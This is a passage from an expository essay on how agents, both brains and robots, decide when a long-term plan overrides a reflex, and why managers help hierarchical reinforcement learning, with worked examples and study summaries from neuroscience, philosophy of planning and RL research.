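But plenty of people go on getting drunk for years. The argument's author suggests that the short-sighted motive is hard to suppress completely, partly because friends and advertising keep reinforcing it, and that it isn't entirely short-sighted. Someone may come to think of themselves as a person who goes to parties, which gives them a reason to care about next week too. A resolution made in the morning also has to survive the evening, when the short-sighted motive is strongest, so the far-sighted motive needs a commitment that is hard to undo later.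 A gambler can make one by leaving most of their cash at home, though they could still get around it by borrowing.

### Looking for the planner in the brain

If a separate planner exists, we should be able to disrupt it and leave the doers working. Fudenberg and Levine argued in 2006 that their model fits the brain better than a model with one self per period. They cited a 2004 study by McClure, Laibson, Loewenstein and Cohen that found different brain areas involved in impulsive and long-term choices.

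McClure and colleagues scanned people's brains while they chose between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. Areas closely connected with the dopamine system, including the ventral striatum and part of the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the rewards was available immediately than when both were delayed. Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active whatever the delay. When people chose the later reward, these areas were more active relative to the dopamine-related ones. The researchers concluded that there are two systems, one of which responds especially to immediate rewards.

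The result could also come from areas that simply track value, because people usually value an immediate reward more than a delayed one. Kable and Glimcher tested this in 2007 by having people choose between $20 now, which was always one of the options, and a larger sum after a delay. They used each person's choices to work out how much that person discounted delayed money, and compared the discounted values with brain activity. Activity in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex followed the value that each person placed on the delayed money. A purely impatient system would have discounted the money more steeply than the person did. If it halved the value for each day of delay, for example, $40 in ten days would be worth about 4 cents. The areas that McClure and colleagues had assigned to the impatient system therefore seem to value rewards at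 long delays as well.

A separate planner could still influence a single value signal. Hare, Camerer and Rangel looked for such an influence in 2009 by scanning dieters as they decided what to eat. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much the dieters valued each food. This activity reflected both health and taste in dieters with good self-control, but only taste in the others. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active when dieters exercised self-control, and its activity correlated with the value signal. The researchers proposed that it adjusts that signal. If so, it would act like Shefrin and Thaler's planner when that planner changes what a doer wants. But a correlation can't show which area influences the other, or whether that influence causes the choice.

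The best causal evidence comes from a 2010 experiment by Figner and colleagues, who used magnetic pulses to temporarily disrupt the lateral prefrontal cortex. Disrupting the left side made people more likely to take an immediate reward over a larger delayed one, even though they judged the rewards to be as attractive as before. Disrupting the right side had no such effect. When both rewards were delayed, disrupting the left side didn't change people's choices.

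This is evidence that something partly separate from valuation contributes to self-control. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that the lateral prefrontal cortex works by changing values, since the judgements should then have changed too. Perhaps judging a reward and choosing one draw on different value signals, or perhaps the area helps people act on a value they have already calculated. Only the second explanation would make the area resemble an override.

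Recordings from individual dopamine neurons in mice seem to weaken the idea of exactly two horizons (Masset and colleagues, 2025). Different neurons discounted delayed rewards at different rates, and a neuron's rate in one task correlated with its rate in another. This pattern resembles the many small learners of Kurth-Nelson and Redish more than it resembles one patient self and one impatient self. However, dopamine neurons signal errors in predicting reward, so the finding concerns how mice learn values and doesn't show how they resist temptation.

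The only part of the planner that the evidence still supports is an area on the left side of the brain that helps people choose a later reward when an immediate one is available. Figner and colleagues could disrupt this area without disrupting valuation, which is some evidence that it is a separate component. They didn't show that it stores long-term goals or gives tasks to other areas, and a flat policy could have a part like it. For example, if the flattened robot keeps the delivery deadline in one memory cell, damaging that cell may make the robot stop at the charger too often, even though it has no manager.

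## What decides when a long-term plan prevails over a reflex?

The delivery robot has a planned route and quick reactions, such as turning away when a sensor touches something. When these conflict, something has to settle which action the robot performs. That could be a manager with the power to override, a plan that is hard to dislodge, a comparison the robot repeats at every step, or a contest between two controllers with nothing above them.

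### Plans that resist reconsideration

In the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how a plan can hold without a manager, an intention is more than a strong desire because it changes how a person thinks afterwards. Suppose someone decides on Monday to take the train to a wedding on Saturday. As Bratman (2017) explains in *Rational Planning Agency*, a plan like this settles a question about the future, so the person can stop comparing trains with flights. It raises new problems, such as which train to catch, and rules out some solutions in advance, such as any train that arrives after the ceremony. The plan also resists reconsideration, so the person doesn't reopen the whole question when they see a cheap flight on Wednesday. People need such plans because they have little time to think and because other people rely on what they have decided.

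The flattened robot's stored subgoal already helps its plan prevail, since "bridge" rules out every turn that leads away from the river. To make the subgoal harder to displace, an engineer could program the robot to replace it only if the bridge is closed or another crossing would save at least five minutes. The earlier pizza example showed how easily a single planner can lose its long-term goal to an urge. A rule about when the stored subgoal may change would protect the long-term goal, and it doesn't have to belong to a separate component.

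In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), Bratman looks for an account of self-government that doesn't rely on a separate inner self directing the agent. He also rejects Ainslie's explanation of willpower as a bargain between successive selves. The self who makes the deal in the morning is no longer around in the evening, so it can't respond if the later self breaks the deal.

Bratman's main test case is a resolution you make in the morning to have only one glass of wine at a party later that day. You know that at the party more wine will seem like a good idea, and that you will regret drinking it the next day. You could make a side bet in advance to give yourself a new reason to stop, or refuse to reopen the question. But people sometimes do reopen it and still keep their resolution. Bratman explains this by a further aim, to govern one's own life over time. Suppose a second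 glass seems worth 10 and stopping seems worth 8. If acting as you planned is worth another 3 to you, stopping is worth 11 in total and you stop.

This aim should not support every plan regardless of how foolish it is. Bratman tests it on a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, in which you receive a large reward for deciding to drink an unpleasant toxin later. The reward depends only on the decision and arrives before you are due to drink, so by then drinking would only make you sick. Bratman answers that plans usually extend to the time when you look back on them. You expect to be glad that you stopped at one glass but to regret drinking the toxin, so the aim supports only the plan to stop at one glass.

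### Why should this morning's plan count tonight?

Brian Hedden, another philosopher, denies that an earlier plan has any authority of its own. *Time-slice rationality* (2015) defends this view as it applies to beliefs. It replaces the standard rules for how your beliefs today should fit your beliefs yesterday with rules about what your present evidence supports and about deferring to people you now regard as experts. Hedden's book, *Reasons without persons*, extends the view to action, on the grounds that past beliefs and actions aren't part of your current perspective. Hedden's *Summary* (2017) treats your earlier and later selves much like two different people for the purpose of judging rationality.

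On this view, the morning's resolution is like advice from a friend. If the friend knows that you judge badly after a glass of wine, the advice is good evidence and you should probably take it. You can ignore it if you have no reason to trust the friend's judgement over your own.

On Hedden's view, the robot can still use its stored subgoal, since the subgoal is part of its current memory. But it isn't required to keep the subgoal just because it chose it earlier.

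Bratman's theory suggests a reply. At the party, you have the aim of governing your life over time, so that aim belongs to your present perspective even though it refers to the past. An agent whose reasons depend only on its present perspective can therefore have a reason to keep an old plan. But this reply leaves much of Hedden's view intact, because somebody without that aim would have no such reason. Bratman argues that rationality puts pressure on planning agents to have the aim, though he describes the result as only a modest conservatism about plans. Critics also worry that merely making a plan could justify following it. In *Planning, time, and self-governance*, a set of replies to critics, Bratman argues that his theory doesn't have this consequence.

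Snedegar (2017), in *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans*, defends a narrower requirement over time, that agents fill in the details of their partial plans. A wedding guest, for example, has to choose a train eventually. On any given evening it may be reasonable to leave the booking until tomorrow, but a guest who does this every evening will miss the wedding. Hedden has allowed that there may be requirements on reasoning as a process, provided they derive from more basic requirements on the agent at each moment.

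The disagreement is about what an agent ought to do, so a designer can still build either kind of robot. Researchers can separately test how much a robot gains by sticking to its plans.

### Bold and cautious agents

*Introducing the Tileworld* describes a simulated robot in a simulated world that changes unpredictably while the robot thinks. Experimenters can adjust both. The hypothesis was that the best strategy for deciding when to think would depend heavily on the world.

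Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested a simplified version of this question. Their agent moved around a grid and scored points by reaching holes that appeared and disappeared. A bold agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsidered at every opportunity. The bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious one wasted time rethinking plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, the cautious agent did better because it could drop a pointless plan and go after a new hole.

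A simplified calculation shows why, and why the time spent planning matters. Suppose there is always a new hole ten steps away, and each hole has a fixed chance of disappearing in the time it takes to walk one step. The bold agent plans once and walks all ten steps even if the hole disappears. The cautious agent replans before every step. A third agent plans once, but replans immediately if it sees that its hole has disappeared. The last three columns give the average number of holes each agent reaches in the time it takes to walk 1,000 steps.

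| Chance that the hole disappears, per step | Time to make a plan, in steps | Bold | Cautious | Replans only if the hole disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 98 | 90 | 98 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 90 | 49 | 90 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 10 | 19 | 24 |
| 20% | 1 | 8 | 2 | 19 |

The cautious agent beats the bold one only if the world changes quickly and planning takes little time. If making a plan takes as long as a step, the cautious agent needs the time of twenty steps to reach a hole, and by then the hole has usually gone. The third agent does at least as well as the others in every row. However, it ignores closer holes that appear on the way, which the calculation leaves out. In a more complex world, it would need a longer list of events that make it replan.

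None of these agents needs a separate manager. Boldness is the number of steps an agent takes before it reconsiders, and a flat policy can keep that count in memory.

### Switching whenever it is worth more

If the robot already knows the value of each option, it can reconsider at every step without making a new plan. Sutton and colleagues give a rule for this. Let $Q(s,o)$ be the value, in state $s$, of continuing the current option $o$ until it ends and then choosing as usual. Let $V(s)$ be the value of choosing an option afresh in that state. At each step, the robot does the following:

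1. It looks up $Q(s,o)$ for the option in force.
2. It looks up $V(s)$.
3. If $V(s)$ is greater, it ends the option and chooses again. Otherwise it carries on.

Suppose the robot loses one point per minute. It is heading for the centre of the market, 4 minutes away, and the customer is another 9 minutes from there, so carrying on is worth −13. The robot has just come within range of the church. Another option would take it there in 5 minutes, and the customer is 5 minutes from the church. Choosing again is therefore worth −10, so the robot turns towards the church and saves 3 minutes.

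Sutton and colleagues prove that, if the values are correct, a robot with this rule never does worse on average than one that finishes every option. The argument starts with a robot that may interrupt only once and must then finish whatever it starts. Interrupting can't make it do worse on average, since it interrupts only where a fresh choice is worth more, and $V$ already assumes that it will finish everything afterwards. In the example, it gets −10 instead of −13.

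If the robot can interrupt a second time, the same argument applies to the rest of the journey, so the second interruption can't make things worse either. The robot might save another 2 minutes by cutting a corner before the church, for a total of −8. Repeating the argument removes the limit on the number of interruptions. The robot does strictly better if it has any chance of reaching a point where it interrupts.

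Interrupting a controller before it finishes can save a lot of time. In one test, a simulated robot crossed an open space using seven controllers, each of which went straight to a landmark. The trip took 600 steps when every controller ran to completion and 474 with interruption. The best possible path took 425, so interruption closed almost three quarters of the gap. In another test, one controller moved a mass from rest to a stop halfway, and a second took it to its final resting position. Interruption cut the journey from more than 200 steps to 121, mostly because the mass no longer had to slow almost to a standstill in the middle.

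In this scheme, the override is part of the termination condition. The manager chooses among options as before, but each option now also ends wherever switching is worth more than continuing. A flattened robot that stores its current option can follow the same rule. The robot may switch so often that no option lasts longer than a step, and then an observer could not see the options in its behavior. They would still be useful, because computing the values can be much quicker with options than with single actions.

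The guarantee depends on the values being right. If two routes really take ten minutes each, but the robot's estimates fluctuate by a minute, it may keep turning back and forth between them. An engineer could prevent most of this by requiring a gain of at least two minutes before the robot switches. The theorem still applies with this margin, since the robot doesn't have to interrupt at every opportunity. The margin gives the robot a little of the resistance that Bratman attributes to intentions.

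A margin helps less with temptation. The guarantee assumes a single standard of value throughout, and the robot that averages two horizons doesn't have one. At half past five, with the charger beside it, that robot values charging at 70 and delivery at 61.5, so under the interruption rule it stops the delivery to charge. By the standard it used at three o'clock, this is a mistake. Interruption lets an agent drop outdated plans, but it can also let the agent act on a preference reversal as soon as it occurs.

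### Habit, planning and uncertainty

In animals, by contrast, a planner and a habit seem to compete to control the same action. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the one with the less uncertain estimate takes control.

The evidence comes mostly from rats that learned to press a lever and then enter a food tray to collect a pellet. Experimenters made the pellets unappealing, for example by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing the pellets with illness. They then tested the rats without delivering any food, so the rats couldn't learn anything new about what the lever produced. After moderate training, the rats pressed much less. After extensive training, they kept pressing even though the pellets no longer appealed to them.

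There were two exceptions. Rats that had learned two actions for two different foods remained sensitive to the change even after long training. Entering the food tray, an action closer to the reward than pressing the lever, also remained sensitive, though Daw and colleagues consider that evidence less persuasive.

Their model explains this pattern as follows.

1. The planner learns which action leads to which situation. To evaluate an action, it searches ahead through the possible consequences, and each step of the search adds some error.
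2. The habit controller stores one number for each action in each situation, an estimate of how likely that action is to lead to a reward in the end. Looking up the number adds no error, but the controller needs a lot of experience to get it right.
3. Each controller also keeps track of how uncertain its estimate is, measured as a variance.
4. For each action, the estimate with the smaller variance counts. The animal then picks actions with higher values more often.

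Suppose a rat has had long training in pressing a lever for pellets, and the pellets are now disgusting. The planner gives pressing a value of 0.1, with a variance of 0.02, while the habit controller still gives it 0.8, with a variance of 0.01. The habit controller's estimate is more certain, so it determines the action and the rat presses. Earlier in training, the habit controller's variance might have been 0.04, and the planner's estimate would have determined the action instead.

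In the simulations, the planner was more certain early on because it made better use of limited experience. The habit controller eventually became more certain than the planner for the lever but not for the food tray, where the planner had fewer steps to search. When the task had two actions (pressing a lever and pulling a chain) and two foods, the controllers had less experience with each action, so the planner kept its advantage. These results match the rats' behaviour.

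The habit in this model relies on a stored estimate of long-run reward, so it isn't short-sighted. Daw and colleagues describe both controllers as pursuing the same ends. A person who walks to work without thinking about the route is serving a long-term aim through a habit. The habit causes trouble only if something changes, such as the office moving, and the stored estimate hasn't been updated.

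The case for separate parts is stronger here than for self-control. Rats with damage to dopamine inputs in the dorsolateral striatum, an area associated with habits, stay sensitive to changes in the food even after long training. Damage to any of several other areas, including part of the prefrontal cortex, makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to these changes. But neither controller sets goals for the other, so neither is a manager, and the arbiter only has to compare two variances. Daw and colleagues suggest, on limited evidence, two brain areas that might make this comparison. They acknowledge that the circuits for habit and planning are more intertwined than their model assumes.

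Daw and colleagues' basic rule also ignores the time and resources that planning takes. Kool et al. (2018) note that planning always takes more of both than looking up a stored value. If the planner has to finish its search before the two estimates can be compared, choosing the habit saves no time or resources. Daw and colleagues mention a remedy, in which the planner searches part of the way and continues only if the likely improvement is worth the extra time.

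### How much control is worth paying for

Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen (2013) put that price at the centre of their theory, in *The Expected Value of Control*. They describe mental control as a signal with two features. Its identity is the task it supports, such as "keep to the delivery", and its intensity is how strongly it supports that task against competing habits. The value of a signal in a given state is

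$$\mathrm{EVC}(\text{signal}, \text{state}) = \sum_i \Pr(\text{outcome}_i \mid \text{signal}, \text{state})\,\mathrm{Value}(\text{outcome}_i) - \mathrm{Cost}(\text{signal})$$

The agent estimates the value of each available signal and chooses the most valuable one. Stronger signals take more effort, so the strongest isn't always the best.

Suppose a person can take 70 now or wait for a reward that is presently worth 98 to them. Without any control, they have only a 10% chance of waiting.

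| Intensity of control | Chance of waiting | Expected reward | Cost | Value of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 72.8 | 0 | 72.8 |
| Low | 60% | 86.8 | 4 | 82.8 |
| Medium | 90% | 95.2 | 10 | 85.2 |
| High | 95% | 96.6 | 20 | 76.6 |

The person chooses medium control and gives in one time in ten. If tiredness doubles the penalties for control, low control becomes the best choice, with a value of 78.8, and they give in four times in ten. This happens even though they value each reward as much as before. Fudenberg and Levine's model of self-control also subtracts a penalty for restraint, but its long-run self can always get the action it wants by accepting that penalty, whereas control here only makes giving in less likely.

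Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen proposed that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, an area on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, estimates these values and selects the signal, and that other areas, including the lateral prefrontal cortex, put it into effect. That would make it something like a manager, but the formula doesn't require one. A designer could instead train a single policy on reward minus cost and have it choose the strength of control along with its actions. The formula would describe both systems equally well, so finding out which arrangement the brain uses requires evidence from the brain itself.

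### A planner on top of instincts

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Willpower, Human and Machine*, applies a similar picture to willpower. Fixed responses, such as growing towards the light, evolved first. Drives such as hunger evolved later, and animals had to work out how to satisfy them, for example by opening the fridge. On this picture, a person's planning module pursues abstract, long-term goals and competes with older, simpler instincts. Which one wins depends partly on built-in rules and partly on which has earned more reward in the past. Alexander suggests, only as his best guess, that the "I" who tries to resist a bag of crisps may be the planning module.

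Alexander then predicts that AI systems may suffer from weakness of will too. As in Ruthenis's story about the platform game, training might produce quick reactions first and a planner later. The planner would gradually gain influence, but quick reactions could still override it in some situations. Alexander thinks perfectly single-minded systems are possible and will probably arrive eventually, after weak-willed ones.

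It seems plausible that a system that judges its parts by their record will keep following its reactions after its planner has become more reliable. Suppose that in 100 past cases the reactions were right 90 times and the planner 60 times. The system then moves to a new setting where the reactions are right 30% of the time and the planner 95%. Even if the system learns after every case what each part would have got right, the planner's total of correct answers doesn't overtake the reactions' until about the 47th new case. Until then, the system often acts on the worse reaction when it has a better plan available.

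But following a reaction instead of a plan isn't always weakness. If the reaction is more reliable, Daw and colleagues' rule would rightly favour it. A convincing example of a weak-willed AI would need evidence that the system had worked out a better action, that the planner's estimate was more reliable, and that the system followed the reaction anyway. A system that only says it will do one thing and then does another might never have had the plan, or might have changed it.

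Alexander's prediction doesn't require the planner to be a separate module either. It could hold for a single network in which reactions and planning use overlapping parts, as long as they can favour different actions and the network's weights determine which one prevails.

### What decides when to consult the manager?

Suppose a designer gives the robot a manager that can override any reaction. The manager takes two seconds to work out a route, so the robot can't consult it 20 times a second. Something has to determine when to consult it. If a second manager determines that, something has to determine when to consult the second manager, and so on without end.

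The difficulty comes from treating each decision as deliberation. Ideally, the robot would consult the manager exactly when doing so would save more than the two seconds it takes. If nothing unusual has happened, there might be a 1% chance of finding a route that saves a minute. The expected gain is then 0.6 seconds, so the robot shouldn't consult the manager. A "road closed" sign might raise the chance to 50% and the expected gain to 30 seconds, so it should. But the robot can't be certain that deliberating will help until it has deliberated, and estimating the chances also takes time, which it could then ask whether it had spent well.

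A fixed rule ends the regress because the robot applies it without first deciding whether to. The engineer can program the robot to consult the manager when it sees a closure sign, when an option ends or when ten minutes have passed. The rule will sometimes call the manager unnecessarily and sometimes fail to call it when there is good reason to. The Tileworld experiments suggest that a rule that suits a quiet suburb may do badly in a busy town.

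A learned rule can adapt to the town. The engineer could record thousands of moments from past deliveries, run the manager at each one, and note whether the new route saved more time than it took to find. A small network could then learn to predict from the robot's current state whether running the manager will save time overall. During a delivery, the robot uses this network to decide whether to run the manager, and the decision might take a millisecond. The engineer already compared the time saved with the time spent during training, when the robot had no parcel to deliver. Someone had to choose how to train the network, but no one has to repeat that choice at every step.

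Either way, the rule at the top is a flat policy that maps the robot's state and memory to one of two actions, "consult" or "carry on". So even a robot with several layers of managers depends on a rule that no manager supervises. An agent needs some way to decide when a plan prevails, but that doesn't by itself show that it needs a manager, because adding one only creates another decision for such a rule to settle.

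This also limits how well a manager can protect long-term aims. A far-sighted manager can't help at half past five if the rule for consulting it doesn't respond to chargers. A learned rule depends on what the engineer rewarded in training. If the score counted only collisions and delays within the next minute, the robot would learn to consult its manager about obstacles but hardly ever about the deadline.

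## Why does adding a manager often help an agent learn?

Every fully observed task has a good flat policy, but an agent still has to find it, and adding a manager often helps the agent find it faster. Later experiments suggest that most of this benefit comes from how two-level agents collect and use experience, and that a flat agent can often get the same benefit in other ways.

### How a manager and a controller learn together

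In 1993 Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed feudal reinforcement learning, in which a manager sets tasks for the level below and rewards that level for carrying them out. A controller told to reach the bridge earns its reward by getting there, even if going there was a mistake. The mistake lowers the manager's reward instead, because that reward depends on the delivery. The controller can therefore learn to reach places before the manager has learned which ones are worth reaching.

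HIRO, the system in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is a later version of this idea for simulated robots. It works as follows.

1. Every $c$ steps, the manager observes the state and picks a subgoal, such as "10 metres east of here".
2. The controller chooses the elementary actions. After each one it receives a reward equal to minus the remaining distance to the subgoal, which *SHIRO* (2022) writes as $-\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert$.
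3. After $c$ steps, the manager receives the sum of the task rewards from those steps and picks again.
4. Both parts store their experience and keep training on it.

If the subgoal is 10 metres east, a one-metre step east gives the controller a reward of −9, and a one-metre step north gives it about −10.05. The controller learns something from every step, even on afternoons when no parcel arrives.

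Option-critic, a method from 2017, trains options without subgoals. It adjusts the manager, the options' policies and their termination conditions to increase the task reward. The designer hopes the options will specialise, so that one learns to cross streets and another to follow the river.

### Fewer decisions between an action and its reward

Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps and the manager makes a decision every 10. The manager then makes 100 decisions, and the controller has 10 steps to carry out each one. The usual learning rule updates the value of a state from the value of the next one, so information about a reward moves back one decision at a time. It has to move back through 1,000 steps to reach the first action of an agent without a manager, but through only 100 decisions to reach the manager's first. Researchers call this a shorter effective horizon.

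In the training rule that Nachum and colleagues describe, the manager discounts future rewards once per decision, whereas the options formalism discounts them at every time step. If the manager decides every 10 steps and the discount factor is 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 37% of its value for the manager and about 0.004% for a flat agent, which has no manager. A flat agent with a factor of 0.999 would also keep 37%, but credit for the reward would still have to pass back through 1,000 steps.

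A flat agent can shorten the chain by using multi-step rewards, while still choosing every action itself. It adds up the rewards from, say, 10 steps and then uses the value of the state it has reached, instead of looking at one step at a time.

de Vries, Moerland and Plaat (2022), in *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a hierarchy offers anything beyond this. Their agents moved around small grids and stored values in tables, which prevented them from generalising between similar states. In one experiment, the flat and hierarchical agents passed rewards back equally far. The hierarchical agents still generally learned better, even when a flat policy had collected the training data. One reason is that they get more lessons from each journey. Whenever such an agent reaches a state, it can pretend that the manager had asked for that state and update its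 values at several earlier states accordingly.

Flat agents that passed rewards back as far as possible were still competitive, especially on the smaller grids. Extra levels could also slow the start of training. On a 20-by-20 grid, the first episode took a flat agent about 3,100 steps on average and a three-level agent about 8,000. The lower levels had quickly become good at reaching goals, but the untrained top level was choosing those goals at random.

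### Disappearing options and changing controllers

*Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains that options that learn only from the task reward tend to disappear, because elementary actions are enough to solve any MDP. The options may end after almost every step, so the manager has to make almost every decision. Or one option may learn the whole task, leaving the manager with nothing to do. Options that end too soon are still a problem for option-critic, according to *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026).

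Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, explain why options in option-critic become more likely to end as training continues. The method compares the current option's value with that of the best available option. If the current option is worth 10 and the best is worth 11, training makes the current option more likely to end. If the current option is the best, the difference is zero and its probability of ending doesn't change. The comparison therefore never makes an option less likely to end.

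*When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) prevents this with a deliberation cost, the same kind of margin that kept the delivery robot from turning back and forth between two routes. With a margin of 2, the one-point advantage no longer ends the option. In the paper's experiments, options lasted longer with this cost, and the agent mostly switched options at intersections. But a designer chooses the size of the margin, so we can't conclude from these results that the task reward alone favours longer options.

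Training the manager is also difficult because its controllers change while it learns. Suppose that in the first week the manager picks "bridge" and the clumsy controller ends up in the park. By the third week the controller can reach the bridge reliably, but the manager's old records still make "bridge" look like a bad choice. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) describes two ways to correct these records. HIRO replaces the old subgoal with the one that would make today's controller most likely to repeat the recorded actions. Another method, HAC, replaces it with the place the robot actually reached, here the park. That subgoal fits what the old controller did, but today's controller may act differently when given it.

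A simpler remedy is to train the controller first, then freeze it. *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a three-dimensional virtual world where an agent had to pick the right key to open a gate. The controller learned to follow written instructions by imitating people. The manager then learned to issue an instruction every 8 steps, both by imitating human instructors and from the task reward. This agent learned two easy tasks and two hard ones that required it to look around to find out which key it needed. A flat agent with access to the same human data learned only the easy tasks.

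The comparison shows that the manager helped, but it can't show why, because two things could explain it. The manager had fewer decisions to learn, and it also experimented with whole instructions such as "Drop it", which are more likely to achieve something than random motor commands.

### How much of the benefit is exploration?

Nachum and colleagues separated these explanations in 2019. They used a simulated four-legged robot, known as an ant, on four tasks:

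- In AntMaze, it had to reach the end of a U-shaped corridor.
- In AntPush, it had to push an obstacle aside to reach a target.
- In AntBlock, it had to push a small block to a target.
- In AntBlockMaze, it had to do the same in a maze.

HIRO and two other hierarchical methods performed well, while flat agents made almost no progress, even with multi-step rewards. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, and the results are averages over 5 runs.

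HIRO's manager normally sets a new subgoal every 10 steps while collecting experience, and each of its training examples also covers 10 steps. Nachum and colleagues varied these two intervals separately. For training, the interval had to be longer than one step for the agent to do well in AntMaze and AntPush, but lengthening it further brought no consistent benefit. For collecting experience, longer intervals tended to help in every task except AntMaze. But even with a new subgoal at every step, the hierarchical agent often made progress where the flat agents had made almost none, so the length of the interval couldn't explain the whole gap.

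The next experiment added a "shadow", a flat agent that trained alongside the hierarchical one. The shadow's training data came 70% from its own experience and 30% from the hierarchical agent's. If the manager helped mainly by making learning easier, the shadow should have done much worse than the hierarchical agent, because it had to learn from elementary actions. With rewards summed over 3 steps, it did about as well on three tasks and slightly worse in AntMaze. The flat agent could learn the behaviour once it had good examples, which it had failed to find on its own.

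An agent with subgoals finds more because it keeps moving in one direction for longer and so travels farther. An agent that takes 1,000 steps, each in a new random direction, typically ends up about 32 step-lengths (the square root of 1,000) from where it started. If it keeps each direction for 10 steps, it makes 100 moves of length 10 and typically ends up 100 step-lengths away. A simulated ant that moves its joints at random may not even take a step, whereas a trained controller given a subgoal makes it walk somewhere.

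Nachum and colleagues then gave flat agents similar ways of exploring, without a manager that learns.

- **Explore & Exploit** trains one policy to earn the task reward and another to reach randomly chosen places. Every few steps it picks one of them at random, the second with probability 0.2.
- **Switching Ensemble** trains five policies on the task reward and picks one at random to act for several steps.

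Each method roughly matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit fell short in AntBlockMaze, and Switching Ensemble did in AntPush. Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy on these tasks came from exploration and the rest from multi-step rewards.

However, these alternatives still use several policies during training, with a rule that switches between them. They did worse when the policies shared one network than when each had its own, as did HIRO. The experiments are therefore better evidence against the need for a learned manager than against the usefulness of separate parts. They also covered only a few designs and didn't test whether a controller trained for one task helps with another.

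Two papers from 2026 support the emphasis on exploration. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* attributes its hierarchical agent's success in NetHack, a long and complicated dungeon game, to exploration. Liu and Jing studied option-critic, a method known for learning faster when it has more options. They tested it on a grid of four rooms and made every option end after a single step. The average journey still fell from 963 steps with one option to 123 with eight, almost the same improvement as when the agent learned when to end each option (963 to 117).

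Liu and Jing found that a typical option was stuck on a bad action in about 60% of states, because its policy had settled on the first action that looked good and stopped trying others. The share of states where every option was stuck fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight, even though the extra options didn't make any single option better.

Adding exploration fixed the problem more directly. In a version with a reward only at the goal, Liu and Jing added 10% random actions for the second half of training. With a single option, the average journey fell from 307 steps to 55, and it got shorter in all 350 runs. Without the random actions, the agent needed eight options to reach an average of 56 steps. A manager with one option has nothing to choose between, so the improved agent was in effect flat.

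The other part of Nachum and colleagues' explanation, multi-step rewards, also has some recent support. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) reports a 76.0% success rate for HIRO on the Reacher task. The paper's own method reached 96.1%, but a comparison method that relied only on multi-step targets reached 95.4%.

### Why managers help with fixed data

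Managers often help even when an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings, where exploration can't explain the benefit. Zhou and Kao investigated why. Their agents learned from recordings of movement without rewards and then had to reach whatever goal they were given. Each training example used one state from a recording as the starting point and a later state as the goal.

The leading hierarchical method was HIQL (hierarchical implicit Q-learning). It learns one value function, which estimates how close each state is to each goal, and derives two policies from it, a manager and a controller. According to *NFTR* (2026), the manager proposes a compressed description of a state a fixed number of steps ahead, and the controller chooses actions that lead to that state.

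Zhou and Kao compared three agents on antmaze-large-navigate, a set of recordings of an ant walking through a large maze. A flat baseline with the same kind of value function succeeded 16% of the time. A flat policy that during training used a manager's subgoals to judge which actions were good succeeded 55% of the time. HIQL without the compressed descriptions succeeded 90% of the time.

The rise from 16% to 55% fits an earlier explanation of HIQL's success, which is that value estimates for distant goals are too noisy. Suppose the ant is in a straight corridor, 500 steps from a goal worth 1 on arrival. The discount factor is 0.99, and each value estimate is wrong by about 0.001.

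| Decision | Options to compare | Difference in true value | Difference relative to the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat policy | One step towards or away from the goal | 0.00013 | 0.13 times |
| Manager | A subgoal 25 steps towards or away from the goal | 0.0033 | 3.3 times |
| Controller | One step towards or away from a subgoal 25 steps ahead | 0.016 | 16 times |

The error is much larger than the difference the flat policy has to detect. The manager compares places far enough apart to differ noticeably, and the controller compares actions whose effects show up soon.

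The remaining gap, from 55% to 90%, came from the training examples. HIQL's controller learns from states that the ant reached within a fixed number of steps, so the recorded action was usually a sensible way to get there. The 55% agent judged recorded actions against subgoals that the manager generated. Few of those actions were good ways to reach the subgoals, so the agent had fewer good examples to copy.

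*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) argues that even with perfect value estimates, a flat policy has a more complicated rule to fit. The right first turn towards a distant goal depends on the layout of the whole maze, whereas the right turn towards a nearby goal depends only on the surroundings. A manager can still be affected by noise, however. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaced only the value function that trains HIQL's manager, and success rose from nearly 0% to over 80% on two maze datasets.

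### Moving the division into training

Zhou and Kao used these findings to design SAW (subgoal advantage-weighted policy bootstrapping), which produces a single flat policy. Training has three stages.

1. SAW learns a value function from the recordings.
2. It trains a short-horizon policy, $\pi^{\mathrm{sub}}$, to reach states that are a fixed number of steps ahead, 25 in the mazes.
3. It trains the final policy, $\pi_\theta$, to reach goals at any distance, partly by copying the short-horizon policy.

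Each training example contains a state $s$, the recorded action $a$, a final goal $g$ and a waypoint $w$ that comes later in the same recording. The third stage maximises the average, over many examples, of

$$u\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s,g)\;-\;v\,D$$

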